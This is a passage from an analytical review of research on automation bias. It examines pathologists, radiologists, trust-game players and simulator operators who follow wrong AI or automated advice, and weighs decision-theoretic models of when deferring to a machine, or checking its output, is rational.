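For half of the images in each round, the experts had only ten seconds, with a countdown on the screen. The number of bad switches was 19 out of 280 both with and without the countdown. But Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bad switches more severe, because the experts' final estimates in these cases were 27.79 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.42 points without it.

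That conclusion rests on 19 cases in each condition, and the errors varied a lot from case to case. If the cases are treated as independent, the 8.37-point difference is only about 1.35 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues considered the sample unsuitable for their usual tests and only described the averages.

There is better evidence that time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI in general. On a scale from 0, for ignoring the AI's figure, to 1, for adopting it, they averaged 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. But this fits saving effort at least as well as it fits overtrust. Having only ten seconds to decide gives people a reason to rely on a machine, but no obvious reason to trust it more.

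### The pull of the AI's number

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same experiment, with the same 28 experts, 560 estimates and 38 bad switches, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result. It adds an analysis of anchoring and some information about how confident the experts were.

Researchers who study advice often measure its influence with a figure called the weight of advice. If I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate, the weight w is:

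w = (F − I) / (A − I)

Someone who starts at 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rearranging the formula gives F = (1 − w)I + wA, so the final estimate is a weighted average of the person's own figure and the advice. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model of this kind to the 560 estimates. The coefficients were 0.55 for the experts' earlier estimates and 0.44 for the AI's predictions. Under time pressure, they were 0.50 and 0.48.

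Averaging can produce a bad switch even if the expert doesn't consider the AI's judgement better than his own. If the true figure in the example is 15%, moving from 20% to 30% takes the expert across the threshold from a correct answer to a wrong one, although he gave his own figure and the AI's equal weight. Anchoring could therefore explain many of the 38 cases. Rosbach and colleagues regard anchoring as one aspect of automation bias, so on their view the two explanations don't compete. Anchoring does compete with overtrust, however, if people move towards the AI's number whatever they believe about its reliability.

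The size of this pull is uncertain. The AI's prediction and the expert's second judgment both depend on the same image, so they would agree to some extent even if the expert ignored the prediction. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that regression weights are hard to interpret when a person and an adviser have the same information.

The 0-to-1 scale of reliance ignores the direction in which people change their estimates. It divides the distance between a person's first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the AI's. An expert who starts at 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and moves down to 10% has moved away from the advice, but the formula still gives him a reliance score of 10 / (10 + 30), or 0.25. The scale can therefore count ordinary changes of mind as reliance on the AI.

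The experts also seemed to distinguish good advice from bad. When the AI's prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, the prediction had a coefficient of 0.74 and the first estimate 0.26. When the prediction was further from the truth, the coefficients were 0.30 and 0.64 respectively. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the experts could not fully disregard poor advice "even when they likely recognized" that it was less reliable.

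That would be a clear case of strong automation bias, but the experiment did not record what the experts recognised. The difference between the two sets of figures may also come partly from the experts making a second estimate. An expert whose first estimate was unusually poor would probably do better the second time, which would bring him closer to the AI's estimate if that was nearer the truth.

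### How sure the pathologists were

Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the pathology study did not control for confidence, so the experts may have switched because they were unsure of their own estimates. According to the 2026 paper, the experts did rate their confidence in each estimate, from 1 to 5, in both rounds. Their average rating rose from 3.30 without the AI to 3.64 with it.

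Experts who were more confident in the first round relied slightly less on the AI in the second, by about 0.03 per point of confidence on the 0-to-1 scale. More experienced experts also relied on it less. This agrees with Lee and Moray (1992), who found a trade-off between people's trust in automation and their confidence in themselves. People may defer to a machine they don't trust much if they trust their own judgement even less.

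High confidence in the second round was correlated with more reliance on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured by the AI may make people depend on it more, but people may also feel more confident because their estimates match the AI's.

Rosbach and colleagues do not report confidence separately for the 67 switches, so their results don't show whether the experts who gave up correct estimates had been sure of them. Another researcher could probably find out from the published participant data.

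### Advice against one's own prediction

A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, using a design that Schreck, Klingbeil and Grüzner had described a year earlier, gets closer to strong automation bias because participants formed a judgement just before they received advice. They played a game in pairs for real money. The first player could keep a sum of money or give it all to a partner, and the researchers tripled any money given. The partner could then keep everything or return half. Players changed partners every round, and the first player could see how the new partner had behaved before. In one round, the first player also received advice, which the researchers presented as coming from either an AI or an expert.

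In the published version, Jovchevski and colleagues ran six rounds, with the advice in the fourth. Some of the first players had looked at their partner's record and judged that he was very likely to defect and keep the money. Without advice, 6% of these players cooperated by handing over their money. When advice labelled as AI urged them to cooperate, 44% did so. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

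The payoffs in the 2023 design indicate roughly how much the players would have had to trust the AI. A player who hands over his money gets back one and a half times the sum if his partner cooperates and nothing if the partner defects, so on average he gains only if the chance of cooperation is above two thirds. If he puts that chance at 10% before the advice, he has to believe that the AI is right about 95% of the time for its advice to raise it to two thirds, even if the AI has information that he lacks. According to the 2023 description, the AI based its advice on the same record the player had seen. If the 2024 experiment kept these rules, and the players cared mainly about money, many of them must have believed that the AI was very accurate or followed it for some other reason.

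This is the strongest evidence in the group for the overtrust account, because the players had the contrary evidence in front of them and had drawn a conclusion from it. Anchoring is an unlikely explanation, because they had judged the partner before the advice arrived and were making a yes-or-no choice rather than estimating a number. If any suggestion could sway them, advice with the expert label should have done so too. The label "very likely" gives some idea of how strongly they expected the partner to defect, but it does not measure their confidence, since a player might think a partner very likely to defect and still doubt his own ability to predict people.

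The experiment measures overtrust only indirectly, because nobody knew how reliable the AI's advice was, and so how much trust it deserved. Schreck and colleagues treat the willingness to follow counterintuitive advice as an indicator of overtrust. They reason that the players received advice only once and had no experience in the game that gave them reason to think it was better than their own judgement. But the players may already have had a favourable opinion of AI, and whether that opinion was too favourable depends on how good the advice was.

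Players might also have followed the AI without believing it. Schreck and colleagues discuss Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which people followed orders against their better judgement when they did not bear the responsibility, and Asch's, in which people conformed to a group. A player may have wanted an excuse to cooperate, or something to blame if he lost his money. Similarly, Skitka linked commission errors to the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility. But the wish for an excuse would not easily explain why the expert's advice had so little effect, since an expert could serve as an excuse just as well.

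Jovchevski and colleagues report the percentages but not the number of players each is based on, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. If few players thought their partner was very likely to defect, the experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect of the expert label.

*Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, used a similar game and found that people followed advice about equally often whether it supposedly came from ChatGPT or from another participant. This is weak evidence against the original result. The study tested 71 people, mostly students, though Voorter calculated that it needed at least 104. The other participant was not an expert, and the advice appeared two seconds after the partner's record, before the players had stated any judgement of their own. The thesis therefore tests whether an AI label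 makes advice more persuasive in general, not whether people abandon a judgement they have already made.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found some of the largest errors in this literature, but it can't easily show whether they reflect weak or strong automation bias. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggested category was correct for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

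Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These figures do not measure how much worse the radiologists did than they would have alone. Correct suggestions probably helped them, so their unaided accuracy on similar images may have been below 80%. Accuracy still fell so much, especially in the less experienced groups, that the wrong suggestions must have changed many of their answers.

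A radiologist who gave the wrong category may have accepted the suggestion after a quick look. He may instead have examined the image closely, reached the right category and then changed his mind, or he may have let the suggestion influence what he thought he saw. Comparing accuracy under right and wrong suggestions cannot separate these possibilities, because it does not show what he thought before he saw the suggestion or how confident he was. Anchoring could explain the result, since a suggested category is an obvious starting point for choosing between categories.

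The design does make overtrust likely. After ten correct suggestions in a row, a radiologist would have had good reason to expect more than the 70% accuracy that followed. But that expectation might have led him either to overrule his own reading or not to examine the image carefully.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment that recorded radiologists' eye movements. When the AI wrongly gave no sign of cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%, and they fixed their eyes on the images less often and for less time. This suggests that at least some of the errors were the weak form. However, the readers did not necessarily stop looking altogether, and these were omission errors, which may work differently from choosing the wrong category.

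When an AI wrongly marks part of a scan as suspicious, the mark draws the reader's attention there, so he is less likely to miss that spot. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' ratings of 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans that the AI had wrongly marked, the inexperienced readers gave 19 of 30 ratings as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced readers stayed at 19.

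The false marks were on real features that can resemble an aneurysm, such as a widening where an artery branches. The inexperienced readers had probably looked at these features before raising their ratings, so failing to look is a less plausible explanation here than for the missed cancers. The unaided ratings allow a comparison, but they don't show whether a reader remembered or formed the same judgement when he saw the mark. He may have trusted the AI over his own view, or the mark may have made an ordinary artery look suspicious to him.

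## People who check but do not take in what they see

A pilot can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows, and then follow a false fire warning without realising that the gauge contradicts it. He has checked the gauge, but he hasn't chosen to trust the warning over it. The dispute between the cognitive-heuristic and overtrust accounts is mostly about people who don't check and people who check and understand what they see, so it largely leaves out cases like this.

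Manzey and colleagues reported two experiments in which some people seemed to check information without taking it in. They called this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and compared it to inattentional blindness, in which people can miss something even while looking at it because their attention is elsewhere. The most direct evidence comes from only four students. But if the effect is common, it changes how to interpret any study that records only whether people looked.

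### A record of every reading

The participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a remote space capsule. The system kept the oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until a fault occurred, such as a valve that leaked or stuck open. An alarm then came on, and the participant had to identify the fault and send the right repair order. Most participants had an automated aid that displayed a diagnosis along with the alarm. Meanwhile, the participants had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

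The screen hid the tank levels, flow rates and graphs that could confirm or contradict the diagnosis. Participants had to click on each one to see it for ten seconds, and the computer logged every click. Each fault had its own symptoms, so the researchers could list in advance the readings needed to check each diagnosis, then compare that list with what each participant had opened between the alarm and the first repair order.

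Under this method, a participant who had looked at the nitrogen flow just before the alarm, and remembered it, would count as not having checked it. But opening a reading counts as checking it, whatever the person did during the ten seconds.

### Eleven students who had opened everything

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students worked in four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault by hand. The second group's aid gave only a diagnosis, the third group's also listed the actions to take, and the fourth group's carried out those actions once the student had confirmed them. All the students had learned to diagnose faults by hand and passed a test on it. The experimenters told those with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses before sending a repair order.

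The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without one identified the fault correctly. The comparison slightly favours the unaided group, who by then had far more practice at diagnosing faults by hand. But the aided groups got 81% to 86% of diagnoses right when they worked by hand at the start of the experiment. If the last fault was of ordinary difficulty, six or seven of the 42 might have got it wrong without the aid, so a lack of skill would not explain most of the errors.

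The number of errors varied little with how much the aid did. Six students followed the aid that gave only a diagnosis, seven followed the one that also recommended actions, and five followed the one that also carried them out. This is some evidence against the view that people are more likely to follow an aid that recommends specific actions, although with 14 students per group, the study could detect only a large difference.

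The students checked diligently while the aid was right, opening an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings, with no significant decline over the session. They did open fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues saw as learning to check efficiently. They also checked less thoroughly when checking took more work, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex, which required them to change a setting and watch the effect. Students whose aid did everything were especially likely to skip changing the setting and watching the effect. The drop is small, but it links skipped checks to the effort of checking, evidence that Skitka's flight simulator did not provide.

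Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The students who caught the error had not opened significantly more of the necessary readings than those who missed it.

Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had during the earlier faults, while students who missed it spent about as long as before. Manzey and colleagues inferred that these students had not noticed anything unusual, because people who see that a reading doesn't fit normally stop to think about it, even if they end up accepting the aid's diagnosis. They also thought it unlikely that the students had misunderstood the readings, because the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis and the students had learned to interpret them.

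The difference in time is weaker evidence than it seems. A student who rejected the aid's diagnosis had to work out the correct one before he could send a repair order, so catching the error probably caused some of the extra time. A student who saw a strange reading, assumed the aid knew better and moved on at once would also have taken no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment did not settle the matter and ran a second one to find out what such students had seen.

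### Asking people what they saw

The second experiment used only the most automated aid, with 88 engineering students. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong. The students then answered a questionnaire about which fault the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened and how the critical readings related to one another. The experimenters had told everyone to expect more work after this point, so that nobody would guess the end was near.

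The researchers could now distinguish three kinds of error. Some students had not opened all the necessary readings. Others had opened them all but could not report correctly what they showed. A student who had opened them all, reported them correctly and still followed the aid had discounted the evidence, which is strong automation bias.

Eleven of the 88 students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened every necessary reading. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not give a clear reason for his decision.

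Three of the four students with faulty recall said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right. It was much lower. They may have read the figure carelessly and seen what they expected, or they may have taken in nothing and worked out an answer from the diagnosis when they filled in the questionnaire. They may also have noticed the low flow, dismissed it and then remembered it in a way that fitted their decision, in which case they had discounted the evidence after all. The questions came immediately, which left little time for a memory to change, but the experiment can't exclude this last possibility.

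Forgetting is a less likely explanation. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because a reading that exposes a mistake is easier to remember than one that seems to confirm the aid's diagnosis.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already reported the same experiment in *Misuse of automation* (2010), so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The 2010 paper adds that only students who had passed a 45-minute test of their diagnostic skills could take part, which may be why the second experiment produced fewer errors than the first. Even among students who had never seen the aid fail, only 9 of 44 followed the wrong diagnosis.

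### How the errors compare across experiments

Manzey's group had used the same kind of simulation in an earlier study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008). Of the 23 engineering students tested, 74% followed a wrong diagnosis. About 80% of those students had not checked it completely, and the rest had opened every reading they needed. The counts for this study in the table below were calculated from its percentages.

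| Experiment | Students who received the wrong diagnosis | Followed it | Had not opened every necessary reading | Had opened every necessary reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 study | 23 | 17 | about 14 | about 3 |
| 2012, first experiment | 42 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| 2012, second experiment | 88 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Across the three experiments, about 19 of the 46 students who followed the aid had opened everything they needed. The proportion varied a lot between experiments, probably because the students in 2008 checked much less. They opened only about 60% of the relevant readings on average, and those who later followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 49%, compared with 89% for those who rejected it. Incomplete checks will explain most errors when people check that little, but the errors that remain when nearly everyone checks nearly everything, as in 2012, must have another cause.

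Only the second experiment of 2012 shows what that something else might be, and only for five people, one of whom was aware of the contradiction. If the five were a random sample of people who check fully and still follow the aid, the true proportion who are aware could be from about 1% to 70%. The experiment shows that discounting is not the only possible explanation for these errors, but not that it is rare.

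### The effect of seeing the aid fail

Half of the 88 students had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail. The difference is large, but it would not have been statistically significant if one more student in the first group had erred. Manzey and colleagues do not report whether the two who erred had failed to open a reading or had failed to take it in, so it's unclear whether seeing the aid fail makes people read more attentively or only makes them open more readings.

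Seeing the aid fail at the start made students open more readings. Among those who worked with it for two hours, students who had seen the failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings while the aid was working correctly, compared with 92.0% for the others. The failure also lowered their trust in the aid, which they rated on a ten-point scale. Their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they went on checking almost everything as it returned. Their ratings never caught up with those of the students who had not seen a failure.

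This does not fit the overtrust account well. If people check less because they trust the machine more, checking should have declined as trust recovered. However, the students may have acquired a habit of checking, and two hours may be too short for it to wear off. Their trust also remained lower than the other group's.

A long run of correct diagnoses did not seem to make the students more careless either. Six of the 44 students who had received five correct diagnoses in a row followed the wrong one, compared with five of the 44 who had received 20. Manzey and colleagues had expected a longer run to lead to more errors. They point out that such effects usually develop over months or years at work, and a laboratory experiment has to compress that time into a few hours.

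People who experience one kind of failure may learn to watch only for that kind. Bahner and colleagues gave half of their students a training session in which the aid failed to raise an alarm for two of ten faults, and only told the other half that failures could happen. When the aid first missed a fault in the experiment, 80% of the students who had only been told failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. At the second missed fault, the figures were 22% and 18%, so a single experience nearly closed the gap. But both groups followed a later wrong diagnosis from the aid about equally often, so practising with missed alarms had not taught students to doubt the aid's advice.

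This may help explain why error rates vary so widely across the group's studies. In another 2008 study, by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and some of them had seen wrong diagnoses in training. None of the students in the study with the 74% rate had seen any in training. But both studies were small, so chance could account for some of the gap.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The later results mostly agree about instructions, since the experimenters warned every student who had an aid and errors still occurred. Seeing a wrong diagnosis seems to work better than a warning, though it did not prevent every error.

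### Weak, strong or neither

Whether the four students showed weak automation bias depends on what it means to consult evidence. If opening a reading counts as consulting it, they showed neither form, because the weak form requires failing to consult the evidence and the strong form requires being aware of the contrary evidence. If consulting evidence means taking it in, they showed the weak form.

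The second interpretation seems better, because a student who clicks through four readings without noticing what they show has hardly assessed the evidence. The evidence was also accessible by their standard, since a trained student who paid attention could have recognised the contradiction. Manzey and colleagues treat inattentive checking and incomplete checking as two ways of withdrawing attention, which together account for 10 of the 11 errors in their second experiment. The 1998 definition by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also fits, since it covers failing to process information as well as failing to seek it.

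The student who could not recall how two readings related to each other is a harder case. He may have seen both readings accurately but never compared them, and only the comparison would have shown that the aid was wrong. If so, he was aware of evidence that contradicted the aid without realising that it did. The definition of strong automation bias could include or exclude him. It makes more sense to exclude him, because Jovchevski and colleagues associate the strong form with deference, and a person can hardly prefer a machine's judgement to his own if he doesn't know that the two conflict.

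Inattentive checking may also explain why Skitka's order to check every instruction had so little effect. Some of her students may have looked at the gauge as told and not noticed what it showed.

### What each kind of record can establish

If the screen hides a reading and a person never opens it, he can't have used it in that check. A click log is therefore very good evidence that someone did not look, but much weaker evidence that he saw what he opened. Hiding the readings also changes the task, because a click takes more deliberate effort than a glance. People who have all their instruments in view may look at them more often than these students did and take in less each time.

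Eye tracking suits displays that are always visible, such as a cockpit panel or a mammogram. It can show that people looked less, as it did with the radiologists whose AI missed signs of cancer. But eye movements, like clicks, don't show whether people took in what they saw. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which pilots in a simulator looked at their flight management system's mode indicator and still made errors about the mode.

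Some evidence does not require looking. In a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues also describe, pilots dealt with ice on either the wings or the tail of their aircraft. When an aid gave them wrong information about the ice, they tended to follow the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Neither a click log nor an eye tracker could show whether a pilot had noticed how the aircraft was moving.

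Asking people what they saw comes closest to measuring awareness, but they answer after the decision, from memory. The question also reveals the experiment's purpose, so researchers can usually ask it only once per person. This is why 88 participants, each trained and tested for about three days, yielded only five who had checked everything and still made the error. Asking before the decision would rely less on memory, but it would prompt people to pay attention to the readings, which might remove the effect.

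Asking people for a judgement just before they see the advice is the best way to identify strong automation bias, but it can't show how common the weak form is, because everyone in such an experiment has to examine the evidence first. People at work may not do that.

A better experiment could combine these methods by logging what people open, questioning them straight after the decision and, in some trials only, asking for their own diagnosis before the aid gives one. Comparing trials with and without this request would show how much it changes their behaviour. Even this might not reveal why someone who understands the evidence follows the machine anyway, since the one student known to have done so in these experiments could not explain it himself.

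## When following a machine against contrary evidence is rational

The student who knew that the readings contradicted the aid may have had a good reason to follow it, even if he could not say what the reason was. The aid had just given him at least five correct diagnoses in a row, and he had only recently learned to diagnose the faults himself, so he could reasonably have thought that the mistake was his.

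Jovchevski and colleagues discuss an objection raised by an anonymous reviewer. A sceptic can accept that people follow machines without checking but doubt that the strong form is a bias. The pathologists who gave up their own estimates may have lacked confidence in them and had good experiences with AI, in which case relying on it was reasonable. Strong automation bias would then cover only people who obey a machine they are confident is wrong. The sceptic finds it implausible that such people exist, and a category without clear examples may not be worth keeping.

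How much of the strong form survives this objection depends on how often the machine is right when a person disagrees with it.

### Who is right in a disagreement

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, such as whether a tissue sample contains enough tumour cells for a genetic test, and that both are equally likely beforehand. Whichever answer is true, the machine gets it right with probability r and the person with probability s. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that only the machine is right is r(1 − s), and the chance that only the person is right is s(1 − r). When they disagree, the odds that the machine is right are therefore:

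r(1 − s) : s(1 − r)

If the machine is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, then when they disagree, the odds that the machine is right are 0.27 to 0.07, or about 79%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person who knows these figures should follow the machine in every disagreement. If he sided with it in only a random 79% of disagreements, he would be right in about 67% of all disagreements.

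If the person is right 95% of the time, the odds that the machine is right when the two disagree are 0.045 to 0.095. That is a probability of about 32%, so he should keep his own answer. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to side with whichever is more reliable, however small the difference.

But a person's reliability varies from case to case. A pathologist who is right 70% of the time overall may be right 95% of the time when a sample is far from the threshold and only slightly more than 50% of the time when it is close. If he feels surer about the clear samples than the doubtful ones, he can use his confidence to estimate how reliable he is on a given sample. He should then overrule the machine when he is sure and follow it otherwise.

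This way of reasoning treats a person's own opinion as one more instrument reading. White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, explores the difficulties of doing so. If I treat both of us as thermometers, it seems I can't reasonably trust my convictions over yours unless I already have reason to think I am more likely to be right. Likewise, a pilot could not overrule the warning panel as unreliable merely because it disagrees with him. White suggests that probabilistic considerations make this predicament less bad than it looks. One might also object that a gauge reading is evidence about the engine, whatever the pilot's record. The formula can account for much of this, since a pilot who rarely misreads such a clear gauge has a high s in this case.

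The assumption of even prior odds matters too. Engine fires are rare, so suppose that there is a real fire in only one of every 100 situations in which the panel and the pilot must judge. The panel indicates a fire and the pilot thinks there isn't one. With the panel right 90% of the time and the pilot 70%, the odds of a fire are:

(0.01 / 0.99) × (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7)

When the panel signals a fire and the other source contradicts it, the chance of a fire is only about 4%. Almost all the panel's alarms in such disagreements are therefore false, even though it is the more reliable source. This would justify the pilots' rule that an EICAS message alone is not enough to diagnose a fire.

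Following the machine can still be rational when one mistake would do more harm than the other. Shutting down a healthy engine may do far less harm than leaving a burning one running. In the example where the machine is right in 32% of disagreements, following it is still the better choice if ignoring a correct warning does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as obeying a false one. A person can therefore think that the machine is probably wrong and still be right to obey it. To find a clear case of strong automation bias among people who think the machine is wrong, a researcher would also have to know how harmful they thought each mistake would be.

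### Shared errors and known weaknesses

A person and a machine often make mistakes on the same cases. A badly prepared slide, for example, could mislead both a pathologist and an AI model. If the machine is still right in 90% of cases and the person in 70%, independent errors would make both wrong in 3% of cases. Suppose both are wrong in 8% instead. The machine alone is then wrong in 2% of cases and the person alone in 22%, so the machine is right in about 92% of disagreements.

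Shared errors thus strengthen the case for siding with the more reliable party, because the other party also makes most of its mistakes, and those cause no disagreement. The same holds when the person is more reliable. If he is right 95% of the time and both are wrong in 4% of cases, the machine is right in only 14% of disagreements, compared with 32% if their errors are independent. But shared errors make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. In the first example, an answer that both give is right about 95% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 89% if both are wrong in 8% of cases. A person may therefore be too reassured when the machine agrees with him.

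Knowing about a machine's weak spot can reverse the advice to follow it. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time overall but only 50% of the time on one unusual kind of case, where the person is still right 70% of the time. When they disagree on that kind of case, the odds that the machine is right are 0.15 to 0.35, a probability of 30%, so the person should overrule it. If he doesn't know about the weak spot, he will follow the machine there too. He will often be wrong, but he will have reasoned well from what he knew. Someone who knew about the weak spot and followed the same bad recommendation, on the same evidence about the case, would have made a mistake in reasoning.

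### What a count of mistakes can show

If a machine is right 90% of the time, a person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 340 of 1,000 cases. A perfect reasoner follows the machine in all 340, correcting 270 wrong answers and replacing 70 right answers with wrong ones. He errs in about 21% of the disagreements, and the method used on the pathologists would count all 70 bad switches as automation bias, even though following the machine reduces his total errors from 300 to 100.

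Someone else might follow the machine in a random 90% of the disagreements. He makes 63 bad switches, seven fewer than the perfect reasoner, so he looks less biased. But he also misses 27 good switches, so he is less accurate overall because he trusts the machine too little.

A count of wrong switches therefore does not by itself show bias. Comparing wrong switches with good ones is more informative, because people who switch only when the machine is more likely to be right should make more good switches than bad ones in the long run. The pathologists made slightly fewer good switches than bad ones.

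*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) criticises the usual definition of appropriate reliance, on which people should accept an AI's advice when it is correct and reject it when it isn't. That definition can lead to contradictions. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on the AI too little. Yet researchers who apply the definition often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying too much.

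Guo and colleagues instead measure reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. They call it over-reliance only if that share is higher than it would be for a rational Bayesian, someone who updates beliefs by the rules of probability and chooses the option with the best expected result. In the 90% and 70% example, a rational Bayesian with no other information would always go with the AI when the two disagree, so over-reliance is impossible.

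They also distinguish following the AI too often from following it in the wrong cases. They imagine a rational person who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real participant did but can choose the best cases for doing so. The difference in performance between this person and an unconstrained rational person is what the participant lost through the wrong level of reliance. Any further difference between this person and the participant is what the participant lost by failing to tell when the AI was right.

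Guo and colleagues reinterpret an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with advice from an AI of similar accuracy. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations of the advice made people over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed the AI more often than was best, but they find that this hurt performance much less than choosing poorly which of its answers to accept. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that they would have done better in nearly every condition by always following it.

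However, the rational person in this analysis has an unfair advantage. When every case is different, as with hotel reviews, we can't observe how often the AI is right on any particular case. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat the observed outcome as if it were the true probability, so the rational person almost knows the outcome in advance. This probably exaggerates how much participants lost by misjudging individual cases. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious analysis, which groups similar cases, confirmed their conclusions.

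To detect strong automation bias in an individual, a researcher would need to know how reliable the person and the machine are on that kind of case, and what the person knew about both. The researcher could record the person's answer and how sure they are of it, tell them the machine's record, and then see whether they follow the advice more often than those figures justify. Recording only a yes-or-no answer would not be enough, because it does not show how sure the person is. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting re-arrest and found no fixed rule linking the probabilities participants stated to their yes-or-no decisions.

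Skitka's scenarios came close to this test, but the later trust game did not, because its players had no record of the AI's advice to weigh against their own predictions.

### When checking is worth the effort

People who never look at the contrary evidence can also be reasoning well. Let q be the chance that the machine's output is wrong, c the cost of acting on a wrong output, and k the cost of a check that would certainly expose the error. Checking pays when:

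q × c > k

Suppose that checking an output takes three minutes and correcting a wrong one takes 500 minutes. If the machine is wrong once in 100 times, skipping the check leads to an average of five minutes of corrections, so checking saves time. If it is wrong once in 250 times, the average is two minutes, so checking wastes time. Someone who stops checking in the second case will eventually follow a wrong output even though evidence against it is easily available, and in an experiment would appear to show weak automation bias.

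Skitka's students look less reasonable by the same comparison. They estimated that about 18% of the aid's instructions were wrong, so checking the gauge was worthwhile unless it did more than 18% as much harm as a wrong response. It's hard to say how much a glance at the gauge hurt their tracking of a target, but it would have to be a lot for skipping the glance to make sense.

Most checks are not certain to find an error, and people can choose how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of having missed an existing error shrinks steadily with time. In his main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it costs 600. The chance of an error at which checking starts to pay is then:

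5 / (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%

Above that threshold, the best checking time in minutes is five times the natural logarithm of q divided by the threshold. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, a person should check for almost nine minutes, and he will still miss about one error in six. If it is wrong 1% of the time, he should check for less than a minute and will miss about 85% of the errors. A researcher who saw him check so briefly and then make a mistake might well call him careless, even though he checked for the best length of time.

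Knowing that the machine is reliable enough to leave unchecked is much harder. Lijo calculates that a person would have to check 352 outputs in a row and find them all correct to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. By the same method, those of Manzey's students who received 20 correct diagnoses could conclude only that the aid's error rate was below about 14%. Almost no one in the experiments had enough experience with the aid, by this standard, to justify ignoring contrary evidence.

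In Lijo's model, trusting a machine too much is also worse than trusting it too little. A person who underestimates the machine's error rate by a factor of ten saves about 12 minutes on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has to deal with the extra mistakes. If he overestimates the rate by the same factor, he loses only about seven minutes. These figures apply when the machine errs often enough that both the mistaken person and a well-informed one would check, and they depend on the assumed shape of the search. The direction makes sense, though, because unnecessary checking takes minutes and dealing with a missed error may take hours.

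People who accept a machine's answer because little is at stake can appear to overtrust it. Lijo discusses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because AI did it badly. Consultants with AI finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have judged it accurately and had too little at stake to check its work. The published data fit both explanations. To distinguish them, Lijo suggests varying the stakes or telling participants the AI's error rate. The same doubt applies to many laboratory studies of automation bias, where wrong answers harm no one.

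The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that even someone who divides his attention perfectly will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. An operator who watches several displays can't look at all of them at once, and he should look less often at a display that rarely shows anything wrong. Before calling him complacent, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal monitor would look and show that he looked less often.

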